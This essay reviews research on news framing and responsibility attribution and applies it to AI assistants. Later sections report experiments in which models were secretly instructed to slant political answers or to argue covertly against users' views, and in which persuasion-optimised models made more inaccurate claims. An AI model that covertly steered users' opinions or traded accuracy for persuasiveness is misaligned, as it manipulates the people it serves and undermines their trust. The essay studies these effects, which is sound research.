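They can, but researchers disagree about which kind makes people more likely to blame individuals. Early experiments suggested that television stories about individual poor people led viewers to blame the poor, while stories about poverty as a trend led them to blame society. In some later studies, stories about individuals made people less likely to blame individuals. The same question applies to AI assistants because people ask about their own problems, and the natural answer focuses on the person asking.

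### Who caused a problem and who should fix it

An episodic frame would present burglary through a break-in at one family's home, while a thematic frame would use ten years of burglary figures. In *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017), the FrameWorks Institute compares them to a telephoto lens and a wide-angle lens. In *News Framing Effects* (2019), Lecheler and de Vreese call both frames "generic", meaning journalists can apply them to almost any subject.

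Responsibility attribution is deciding who or what is responsible for a problem. In *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), Shanto Iyengar separated causal responsibility, which concerns how a problem arose, from treatment responsibility, which concerns who should relieve it. People may place the two in different hands. For example, someone may think that a neighbour lost a job through carelessness and still want the council to pay for retraining.

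### Iyengar's television experiments

Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) brought together experiments on crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. In the 1989 study, which covered four of these issues, residents of Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes. In earlier experiments, participants watched seven news stories, only one of which differed between groups, according to course notes titled *Iyengar (1987) “Television News and Citizens’ Explanations of National Affairs”* (2008).

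The episodic stories about poverty showed a person or family in economic hardship. For the thematic versions, Iyengar cut every reference to a poor individual and every glimpse of one. Participants then answered open-ended questions about the issue. Open questions don't suggest an answer, but researchers have to turn the replies into numbers. A simple way to do this is to count the societal causes a person names, $S$, and the individual ones, $I$:

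$$R = \frac{S - I}{S + I}$$

A viewer who blames poverty on factory closures, low wages and laziness would score (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. If the viewer later named four societal causes and two individual ones, the score would still be 0.33. The score shows the balance between the two kinds of cause, so it can miss an increase in both.

Iyengar found that viewers of the general stories tended to blame society for poverty, while viewers of the individual stories tended to blame the poor. Iyengar (1987) also reported that people's explanations of national issues affected how they rated the president. According to the course notes, people who saw a story about an unemployed person supported Ronald Reagan more than those who saw one about high unemployment. Reagan had expected the opposite. *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) recounts that he complained when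 the networks interviewed "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job.

### How strong is the original evidence?

Later researchers describe these results as less consistent than the usual summary implies. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, write that the findings on crime, poverty and unemployment pointed in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with Iyengar's 1987 abstract, which describes explanations as "significantly influenced" by framing. Ostfeld and Mutz say the results varied widely between comparisons and issues. For example, viewers were less likely to blame individuals for national poverty after seeing stories about an unemployed white man, even though those stories were episodic.

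Iyengar took the stories from real broadcasts, so they differed in more than their framing. An episodic story might show an unemployed black man, while the thematic story did not indicate anyone's race. A difference in how the two audiences assigned blame could then reflect attitudes to race.

Dhavan Shah and colleagues raised another problem in 2004. They argued that the comparison mixes two distinctions, between a specific instance and an enduring problem, and between an individual's situation and conditions in society. Stories about work in the small town could combine them in four ways:

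| | One person | Society |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific instance** | A worker loses a job at the mill | The mill closes and 400 people lose their jobs |
| **Enduring problem** | A worker has gone from one short contract to the next for ten years | Unemployment in the town has been high for ten years |

A typical episodic story (top left cell) differs from a typical thematic one (bottom right) on both distinctions, so either could explain a difference in how readers respond. A report on the mill's closure describes a single event but gives readers little reason to blame the workers.

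The evidence that blame affects people's political views is also weaker than the evidence that framing affects blame. Ostfeld and Mutz point out that Iyengar's evidence on political views was mainly correlational, so projection could explain it, since people who already dislike the president may be quicker to blame the government for poverty.

### When sympathy persuades

An individual story can also win support by making readers care about someone. In *Framing Persuasive Appeals*, Gross (2008) had people read a column against mandatory minimum sentencing, in which the law sets the lowest sentence a judge may impose. One version argued in general terms, and two others told the story of a woman who had received a harsh sentence. Her story stirred more emotion, and readers who felt sympathy or pity for her were more opposed to the policy. Yet the general version was more persuasive overall,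 so the woman's story must also have reduced support for the column's position, perhaps because some readers held her responsible for her situation.

In a Danish experiment, Lene Aarøe (2011) also found that individual stories produced stronger emotions than general explanations. Individual stories were more persuasive relative to general explanations when people had stronger emotional reactions.

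Research on charity has found more favourable effects of individual stories. Psychologists change only the identity of the victim, writing that either "Jill" or "dozens of women" have a rare disease. Ostfeld and Mutz report that people consistently want to give more help to the named person. Naming an offender, however, can make people more punitive. These experiments control the wording much better than Iyengar's could, but they mostly measure willingness to help and provide little evidence about what people think caused the problem.

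### Changing only a few words

Ostfeld and Mutz applied the same control to a news story. In February 2009, 742 white, non-Latino American adults read about immigrants who had entered the country illegally to escape persecution and might face deportation. The story referred to the immigrants as "the Lina family" for half of the readers, and as "they" or a crowd for the rest.

The researchers also varied how much the immigrants resembled the readers. In one version, light-skinned immigrants ate onion rings at Roy's Diner and discussed local events. In the other, dark-skinned immigrants ate spicy goat meat at an ethnic food market and talked in their native language about their home country.

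Naming the family made readers less likely to blame the immigrants for their situation, whether or not the immigrants seemed similar to them. This is the opposite of what Iyengar's theory predicts. Similarity did affect support for more open immigration when the story named a family, with readers more supportive if the family resembled them. It made no significant difference when the story named nobody.

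The policy result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.065 (F = 3.41), but meets it when the analysis controls for party and education. The result for blame is slightly stronger, with a p-value of about 0.04.

### Why the later studies disagree

Other studies have found effects in both directions:

| | Subject | Participants | Individual responsibility after individual stories |
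|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Harwood | Abolishing Social Security | 197 US students | Higher, for one of two stories |
| Ostfeld and Mutz | Immigration | 742 US adults | Lower |
| Boukes | Economic crisis | 3,270 Dutch adults | Lower |
| Geise and Maubach | Animal welfare | 143 people | Higher |

Springer and Harwood had students read an article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the American public pension. The article contained either statistics or the story of a retiree who supported abolition. Students agreed with the article more when it contained a retiree's story. A stronger belief that individuals should plan for their own retirement explained part of this effect when the retiree was a 73-year-old chief executive, but the study did not find this when he was a 65-year-old whose memory problems had forced him to stop work. Both men praised hard work and self-reliance, so the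 articles argued for individual responsibility as well as illustrating it.

Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, studied ordinary news use by linking a panel survey to an analysis of Dutch coverage of the 2009–2015 economic crisis. People who had seen more episodic coverage came to hold individual citizens less responsible for the crisis. Among people with right-wing economic views, episodic coverage also reduced the responsibility they assigned to politicians, while thematic coverage increased it. The findings about politicians fit Iyengar's theory, but the finding about individual citizens did not. Because people chose their own news, other differences between them could explain some of these results.

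In *Catch me if you can*, Geise and Maubach (2024) tracked people's eye movements as they looked at articles and photographs about animal welfare. People looked at the episodic versions for longer, and afterwards they held both individuals and politicians more responsible and became more supportive of stricter laws. The thematic versions produced stronger emotions, contrary to what Gross and Aarøe had found.

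The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the stories portrayed different kinds of people. A family facing return to a dictatorship, or a worker caught in a financial crisis, is visibly suffering from something outside their control, whereas the chief executive credited his own effort. On animal welfare, nobody blames the animals, and readers can hold both shoppers and governments responsible. The circumstances described in a story probably matter more than whether it features a person, but nobody has tested this explanation across all four subjects.

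### "Why can't I find a job?"

A user can ask an assistant why one person is out of work or why unemployment is rising. Assistants tend to answer in the terms of the question, so the user's phrasing partly determines whether the answer is framed around an individual case or a general trend.

Suppose a resident of the town has told an assistant about their job search. The mill has closed, and the resident asks why they can't find work. The assistant could give either of these answers:

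| Answer centred on the person | Answer centred on the town |
|---|---|
| Your CV shows no training since 2018. That is probably why 60 applications have brought only two interviews. The mill closed last year with the loss of 400 jobs, and local unemployment has gone from 5% to 9%. | The mill closed last year with the loss of 400 jobs, and local unemployment has gone from 5% to 9%. That is probably why 60 applications have brought only two interviews. Your CV shows no training since 2018. |

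Both answers contain the same facts about the resident and the town, but the assistant orders them differently and presents a different fact as the cause in each. A fact-checker who looked up the figures would find no errors and would have to examine the causal claims separately.

Both causes can be real. Suppose a person with recent training would have got 12 interviews from 60 applications before the mill closed. If old training halves that number and the closure cuts it by two thirds, the resident gets two interviews (12 × 1/2 × 1/3). Retraining alone would raise the number to four, and the return of the mill's jobs alone would raise it to six.

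The closure is then the bigger cause, so the answer about the CV is a poor explanation. It is still useful advice, because the resident can't reverse the closure. An assistant could avoid the problem by separating the two kinds of responsibility, saying that the closure explains most of the difficulty and that training is the part the resident can change.

The effect could be larger across many users than it appears in any one answer. If all 400 mill workers asked about their own applications, each might get sensible advice about a CV without learning that 399 others were in the same position. A local newspaper, by contrast, would probably report the closure as one story. This is an inference from how people might phrase their questions, and no study seems to have compared the causes assistants give for personal and general versions of the same problem.

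### How models explain success and failure

The audits closest to this question ask models to judge individuals. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) reports a test of three models on ten kinds of scenario in which people of different genders, races, religions and nationalities succeeded or failed. The models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to luck or a difficult task. When a scenario described one person, the explanations differed most between men and women.

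Two details complicate this generous pattern. The larger models leaned more toward explanations within the person, and the models were more likely to attribute failure to the person who failed when the scenario included a second person for comparison. If assistants behave the same way, mentioning a colleague who quickly found work could make the resident's difficulty seem more like a personal failing, even though unemployment in the town was the same for both.

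These categories make the results hard to apply to politics. A mill closure could count as bad luck or as a difficult task, and neither category indicates whether an owner or a government should have acted differently. The models were also fairly small, with at most about 70 billion parameters, so current assistants may explain failure differently.

An older test, *Born With a Silver Spoon?* (2024), asked models who was in the wrong in disputes between a poor person and someone else. In one dispute, a laid-off worker had hacked into the unemployment benefits system. The models had to choose a party, so they could not answer that the worker had broken the law and the economy was also to blame. Such a test can reveal prejudice against poor people, but it leaves out the general causes that thematic framing brings in.

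### Would users accept the blame?

No experiment appears to have tested whether users hold different people or things responsible when an assistant gives an individual story rather than a general explanation. News experiments may not predict the effect, because their participants read about strangers, while someone who asks an assistant about their own job search is reading about themselves. Ostfeld and Mutz argue that people readily blame circumstances for their own troubles and for those of people like them. If so, a job seeker might reject an answer that blames their CV.

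The resident might also have asked because they had no explanation of their own, and so accept the one they are given. Even someone who accepts that an old CV is holding them back need not conclude that other unemployed people have the same problem. An experiment would have to ask about both the user's own case and unemployment in general, and measure individual and government responsibility on separate scales. On a single scale, a result like Geise and Maubach's, where both kinds of responsibility rose, could look like no effect.

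## When do framing effects fail?

Framing effects tend to shrink or disappear when people distrust the source, already know the arguments, or hear an equally good case for the other side. These limits offer little protection to someone who asks an AI assistant they trust about an unfamiliar subject, unless the assistant also gives the other side.

### The average effect of a frame

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small when participants met competing frames, which is closer to how people encounter politics.

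To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average opinions of two groups that read different frames, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much opinions vary within a group. By a common convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If opinions follow a bell curve and $d$ is 0.5, a randomly chosen person from the first group will have a higher score than one from the second about 64% of the time. This falls to 56% with a small effect and 50% with no effect.

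In Shu and colleagues' experiment, readers of the liberal and conservative history summaries differed by about 0.4, which is close to a medium effect on this scale. The default version's effect was below the level of a small one. Framing experiments often compare two messages that pull in opposite directions, so their average effect is probably larger than that of an assistant that leans one way.

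The negligible effects on behaviour are less surprising given that a resident who comes to like street cameras after reading about burglaries must still care enough to write to the council or change their vote. Broockman and Kalla similarly found that watching CNN for a month changed Fox viewers' beliefs but had no detectable effect on how they voted.

Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars think. The small effects found when frames compete only partly support this, because two equally strong, opposing frames will produce almost no difference on average even if both sway people.

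### Sources people distrust

In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), the political scientist James Druckman gave people the same frames but attributed them to different sources. In one experiment, a statement about government help for the poor came either from Colin Powell, a widely respected former general, or from Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. In another, an article about a Ku Klux Klan rally appeared to come from *The New York Times* or from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frames had a significant effect on opinions only when people found the source credible.

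Like Nelson and colleagues' Klan experiment, this suggests that frames do more than remind people of something, since Springer can remind people of the cost of welfare as well as Powell can. People seem to treat a frame as advice about what matters and to take that advice only from sources they respect.

A source's credibility also depends on the audience. *Who Said What?* (Hartman and Weber, 2009) used the Klan rally again in an experiment with 274 people and varied the ideology of the source. Among people who identified strongly with an ideology, the frames worked only if the source shared it. A partisan newspaper can therefore frame an issue for its own side but has trouble influencing the other. An assistant has no declared ideology, so it may be able to influence both sides as long as people regard it as neutral.

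### Warning people about an assistant's bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people stop regarding an assistant as neutral. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who each believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation about one such claim with GPT-4.1, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

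Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- **No message.** These people saw only a waiting screen.
- **General notice.** The message warned that AI systems may still be biased and are not definitive sources on contested issues.
- **Partisan warning.** The message warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the person opposed.
- **Stronger partisan warning.** The message added true information linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, with a photograph of Altman beside one of its leading politicians.

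Among people who saw no message, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who saw the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The simpler partisan warning reduced it by 23%. The share of people who gave up the claim entirely was 34% without a message and 22% after the stronger warning.

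The general notice had no detectable effect, although the data would also fit a reduction in persuasion of up to about a sixth. Many chatbots display similar short disclaimers, which therefore probably do little to protect users. A warning may reduce persuasion noticeably only if it tells people that the assistant leans against their side.

People who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the model. DiGiuseppe and Robison found little evidence that these participants lost interest or dismissed its arguments without considering them. Knowledgeable viewers in the 1982 television experiments had similarly resisted the news by thinking of objections.

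Most of the persuasive effect remained even after the stronger warning. Because the model was arguing for the consensus among economists, the warning left people further from expert opinion than they would have been without it. Distrust that protects people from slanted answers can also stop them from learning from good ones.

The experiment also tested open argument, where the user knows which conclusion the assistant is defending. An assistant that only emphasizes burglary over privacy gives a suspicious user less to dispute, because every sentence may be true. A warning might therefore work less well against framing than it did in this experiment.

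### Noticing bias during a conversation

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that tested whether people can protect themselves by noticing the bias without being told. In it, 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a version of GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants did not know it might be biased.

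In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), before and after asking the model about them. In five of eight comparisons with the neutral model, a biased model moved people's opinions significantly in its own direction. Some of the other three comparisons may have left little room for movement. Republicans probably already agreed with the conservative model on conservative subjects, and on liberal subjects even the neutral model made participants from both parties more liberal.

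In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. The table gives the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose model opposed their politics:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
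| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These shifts seem at odds with Hartman and Weber's result, since the models influenced people on the other political side. But the models never stated an ideology, and only 54% of the people who used a biased model said afterwards that it was biased. The budgets were also imaginary, so people lost nothing by changing their minds.

This influence seems to have come partly from framing. Fisher and colleagues classified the budget conversations by persuasion technique, such as repetition or appeals to authority, and found no significant difference in technique between the liberal, conservative and neutral models. The models did differ significantly in the considerations they raised. For instance, the conservative model talked more about security, and the liberal one talked more about fairness and equality.

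Fisher and colleagues found no significant effect of noticing the bias, and concluded that people who noticed it were influenced about as much as people who did not. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because they describe noticing as a control variable, which suggests that they estimated one effect for both biased models together. If noticing halved each model's influence, people who noticed would move less to the right with the conservative model and less to the left with the liberal one. These effects have opposite signs, so a single estimate could be close to zero despite the large reduction in influence.

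The evidence that knowing about AI helps people resist bias has a similar problem. Among Democrats discussing conservative subjects, those who said they knew more about AI than most people moved significantly further in a liberal direction. That counts as resistance only for those using the conservative model, because the liberal model's bias was in the same direction. Two of the budget results also suggested some protection, but only at a looser significance threshold. Participants were not assigned to know about AI or to notice bias, so other differences between them could explain any of these patterns.

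DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is better evidence because they randomly assigned who got a warning. They also gave the warnings before the conversation, since someone who realizes only at the end that the assistant was biased may already have accepted its account of the subject.

### What people already know

A reader's knowledge can weaken or strengthen a frame's effect. A resident who has followed the debate on street cameras can think of replies to a one-sided answer. But a frame has to make sense to the reader, and knowledge helps with that too. If an assistant compares the cameras to the town's failed parking scheme, the comparison will mean little to a newcomer who has never heard of the scheme.

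Some studies of news audiences have found that framing affects knowledgeable people more, while others have found that it affects them less. In *Framing Theory* (2007), a review of this research, Dennis Chong and James Druckman suggested that the findings conflict partly because studies mix up knowledge with firmness of opinion. People who know a lot about an issue have often made up their minds about it. Among people whose opinions are equally firm, those who know more should be more affected by framing, because they can understand and use more of the considerations a frame raises.

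In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the effect of the warnings did not clearly depend on how much people said they knew about the subject. This result is about how people resist a source after a warning, so it does not show whether knowledge protects them from being influenced by the answer itself.

A frame can also seem to fail because participants encountered it, or a similar message, before the experiment and it had already influenced them. Researchers call this earlier exposure pretreatment. Suppose a privacy argument lowers support for cameras by 10 percentage points among people who have never heard it, and has no further effect on people who have. If 80% of residents already know the argument, an experiment will find an average effect of only 2 points. A researcher might conclude that the argument is weak, even though it has already changed many people's minds. Druckman and Thomas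 Leeper showed in 2012 that pretreatment can alter the results of communication experiments.

Pretreatment will make assistants harder to study as more people use them. If an assistant has already given millions of people the same account of an issue, researchers who show that account to some of them will find little effect, because the comparison group will have seen it too.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) tested attitudes towards ranked-choice voting, a policy that many people knew little about, in which voters rank candidates by preference instead of choosing only one. The experiment randomly varied whether AI search results favoured or opposed the system, and whether the AI wrote neutrally or sycophantically, which means flattering users or telling them what they want to hear. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, while sycophancy had a smaller effect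 of its own.

Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting. They may have known the counterarguments, held firmer opinions, or already absorbed the same points. The first two explanations would mean that some people can resist a slanted answer, but the third may mean only that someone else influenced them first.

People who trusted AI more beforehand were less affected by the slant, the opposite of what Druckman's experiments would suggest. Those who held "machine heuristic" beliefs, roughly that machines are more objective or accurate than people, were more affected. One guess is that people who trust AI in general use it often and have learned to check it. Belief in a machine's objectivity, which DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings challenged, may be a better measure of credibility than general trust.

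### When the other side replies

A politician's opponents usually have a reason to offer a counterframe, which stresses considerations on the other side. Klar, Robison and Druckman (2012), in *Political Dynamics of Framing*, give the example of President Bush's State of the Union address in January 2002. About 86% of Americans approved of his handling of security and 31% of his handling of the economy. Bush devoted 49% of the speech to terrorism and homeland security and 10% to the economy. The Democrats had reason to stress the economy instead, and journalists who want to seem balanced often report both sides. Many early framing experiments left out this competition by giving each person only one frame.

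*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) tested opinions on a plan to limit urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. For the growth plan, the strong arguments were preserving open space, in favour, and the economic cost, against. A weaker argument in favour was that compact towns build a sense of community, and a weaker one against was that voters lacked the competence to decide such a technical matter. Chong and Druckman had first asked other people how effective each argument was, so they did not have to infer its strength from the experiment's results.

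Some participants read one argument, while others read several, sometimes including the same one more than once. Strength mattered more than repetition, since a strong argument could change opinion after one reading, while repeating a weak one had little effect. When participants read strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. A weak argument did not offset a strong opposing one, and could even push people further toward the strong side.

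In the earlier weighted sum for the street cameras, burglary stories raised the weight of security to 0.7, which moved the resident's attitude from −0.5 to +0.5. An answer about surveillance that instead raised the weight of liberty to 0.7 would move the attitude to −1.5. Equally strong arguments from both sides would cancel out and leave it at −0.5.

Framing effects fail most reliably when people receive opposing messages together. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the message they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message and formed a firm opinion tended to stick to it.

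Reading balanced news over a month may therefore not produce a balanced opinion on election day. If the resident reads about surveillance in March and asks an assistant about burglary in April, the assistant's answer may influence a vote in May more because it is more recent.

### Both sides in a private conversation

When an assistant gives a resident a one-sided answer about cameras, nobody who opposes the answer sees it. A privacy campaigner can write to the newspaper about a slanted report but cannot reply to thousands of private conversations, so the assistant lacks a check that the news has. The campaigner's own material might reach the assistant through search, but the assistant would still decide how to use it.

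An assistant can supply a counterframe more easily than a newspaper can. It can set out the best arguments on each side in one answer, and Chong and Druckman found that frames cancel when people get both. It can also respond to a user's particular doubts and argue the opposite case within seconds of being asked, which a newspaper columnist can't do for a reader.

How much this helps depends partly on whether users ask. In Fisher and colleagues' first task, about 81% of opening messages just asked what the subject was, and requests for pros and cons were common follow-ups. The biased models still moved opinions on average. The researchers did not report separate results for people who asked about both sides, so those people may have been influenced less. But the biased model's instructions also applied to the pros and cons it listed.

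The assistant would also have to present the other side fairly. Suppose the answer explains in detail how cameras helped to convict a burglar, then adds that some people simply dislike being filmed. It includes both sides, but it pairs a strong argument with a weak one. It would have helped the resident more to learn that the council has not decided who may watch the recordings. Going by Chong and Druckman's results, the weak objection might not help the opposing side, and might even make the cameras look better. The answer would still pass a simple check for balance, and the resident would have less reason to look for anything else.

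Researchers could test this better by measuring the strength of each argument, as Chong and Druckman did. They could have one group rate the arguments without knowing which answer each came from. They could then show other people either the assistant's two-sided answer or a version in which both sides are equally strong, and compare the opinions of those two groups. This would help distinguish assistants that argue well for competing frames from those that only mention them.

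### Checking a second source

A user can also get the other side from another source. In the Reuters Institute survey, a little under half of people who used chatbots for news said they often or always clicked through to the original story. Clicking through can reveal an error in the summary, but it is a poor way to find a counterframe because the assistant chose the story.

Asking a second assistant may not help much either. In the German study, 43% of chatbot users relied on only one, so most had another available. But all eight models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested gave more prominence to the same side of social and economic questions. If two assistants lean the same way, a user may mistake their shared emphasis for confirmation. A newspaper or an advocacy group with a different view is more likely to supply the missing argument, especially if the user reads it at about the same time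 as the assistant's answer.

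## Do assistants that state conclusions go beyond telling people what to think about?

Assistants can also change what people think. In experiments, chatbots that openly argued for a candidate or a policy changed people's opinions within minutes. But the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade and paid people to discuss politics with them. Such conversations are rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say their assistants should not steer users politically.

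Agenda-setting researchers mostly studied news reports, which seldom argue openly for a conclusion. Bernard Cohen's remark that the press is better at telling people what to think about than what to think fits such reports. An assistant can also tell a resident that the town should install street cameras, answer their objection about privacy, and adapt its case to what it knows about them. If these abilities strongly affect people's opinions, the conclusions an assistant argues for could matter more than the issues it draws attention to.

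### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

Hause Lin and colleagues tested open argument by AI models during three election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans rated the candidates, chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated the candidates again. The conversations lasted about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

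The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In 2025 experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm opinions of Trump and had heard most of the arguments, but the experiments did not test this.

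The models used evidence more than emotional appeals, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, though models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Open argument therefore worked even on people who expected it, though these people were also willing to listen to it.

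### Why more facts persuade more people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three British experiments, with a combined sample of 76,977, in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved agreement with a policy by 9.4 percentage points.

The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, and the most persuasive was telling the model to present facts and evidence. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. Adapting the argument to the individual mattered less than the model's size, its training or the instruction to use facts. Conversations were more persuasive than a single written message, which could mean that answering objections helps, or only that a conversation has room for more claims.

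Using more facts also made the models less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of the usual 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, up from 16.0%.

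The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones. The most persuasive conversations still contained about 15 accurate claims, three times the usual number, so a model could probably be very persuasive without any false ones.

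A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the importance of quantity more directly. It compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and wrote 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. The researchers then limited a model to human speed and length, which cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. It did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI, but it still moved opinions by almost 10 points. Cutting two thirds of the claims removed only about a third of the effect, so an assistant's replies can be persuasive without being long.

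Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

Much of the effect fades. In the experiments with 19 models, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

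Open argument can also change what people do, whereas framing experiments have mostly failed to show an effect on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested political behaviour and also compared a model with human persuaders. In that comparison, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants could donate again about four and a half months later.

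### Does the verdict itself persuade?

An assistant's stated conclusion may matter less than the material that comes with it. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Zekun Wu and colleagues had 304 Americans judge factual claims and opinions, read an AI response to each one, and judge them again. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Participants answered on a slider that they couldn't leave at the midpoint, so the researchers could tell whether people switched sides or only changed how strongly they held a belief.

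Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted participants' ratings on the slider but were less likely to make them change sides. Some participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. A firm verdict therefore seems to add little to a detailed case and may even put some people off.

Writing assistants can influence people without stating a conclusion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant, built on a model from the GPT-3 era, that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

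*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Someone writing to the council about street cameras might sincerely accept three suggestions about burglary and never think of privacy. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect. Its assistant was also deliberately opinionated, so ordinary autocomplete may have less influence.

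### Is a long list of facts a form of emphasis?

The content of a one-sided answer is largely framing. A chatbot that gives 37 claims in favour of street cameras and none against is using an extreme form of emphasis framing. Rand told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

But facts can also persuade by changing what people believe. A resident who learns that the council will delete recordings after two days may decide that the cameras hardly threaten liberty, without caring any less about liberty. These experiments measured overall agreement, so their results cannot separate this effect from the effect of emphasis.

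Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The third effect would closely resemble agenda-setting, in which readers infer an issue's importance from how much space it gets.

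Unlike emphasis, open argument lets the user see which side the chatbot is on and allow for it, as people did when researchers warned them that ChatGPT was biased against their party. But it also lets the chatbot answer the objection holding a particular user back, while an answer that only stresses burglary leaves the privacy objection unanswered.

Researchers could measure the effect of a stated conclusion by giving people the same claims with and without one, and the effect of selection by comparing a one-sided set of claims with a balanced one. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared an opposing chatbot with a balanced one in an experiment with 83 participants in three groups. Of the people who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for the balanced one. The size of the gap is very uncertain with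 so few participants, but some people also changed their minds after hearing both sides.

### A slanted assistant in daily use

If AI companies "put a thumb on the scale", Rand said in a comment that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, they could meaningfully change people's minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building an assistant of their own. Registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks, for tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

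- **Hidden persuasion.** The assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **No persuasion.** The assistant had no such instructions.
- **One open conversation.** People used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

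The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of about 21 percentage points and 1 point. The effect of hidden persuasion on opinions only just reached statistical significance, in a one-sided test.

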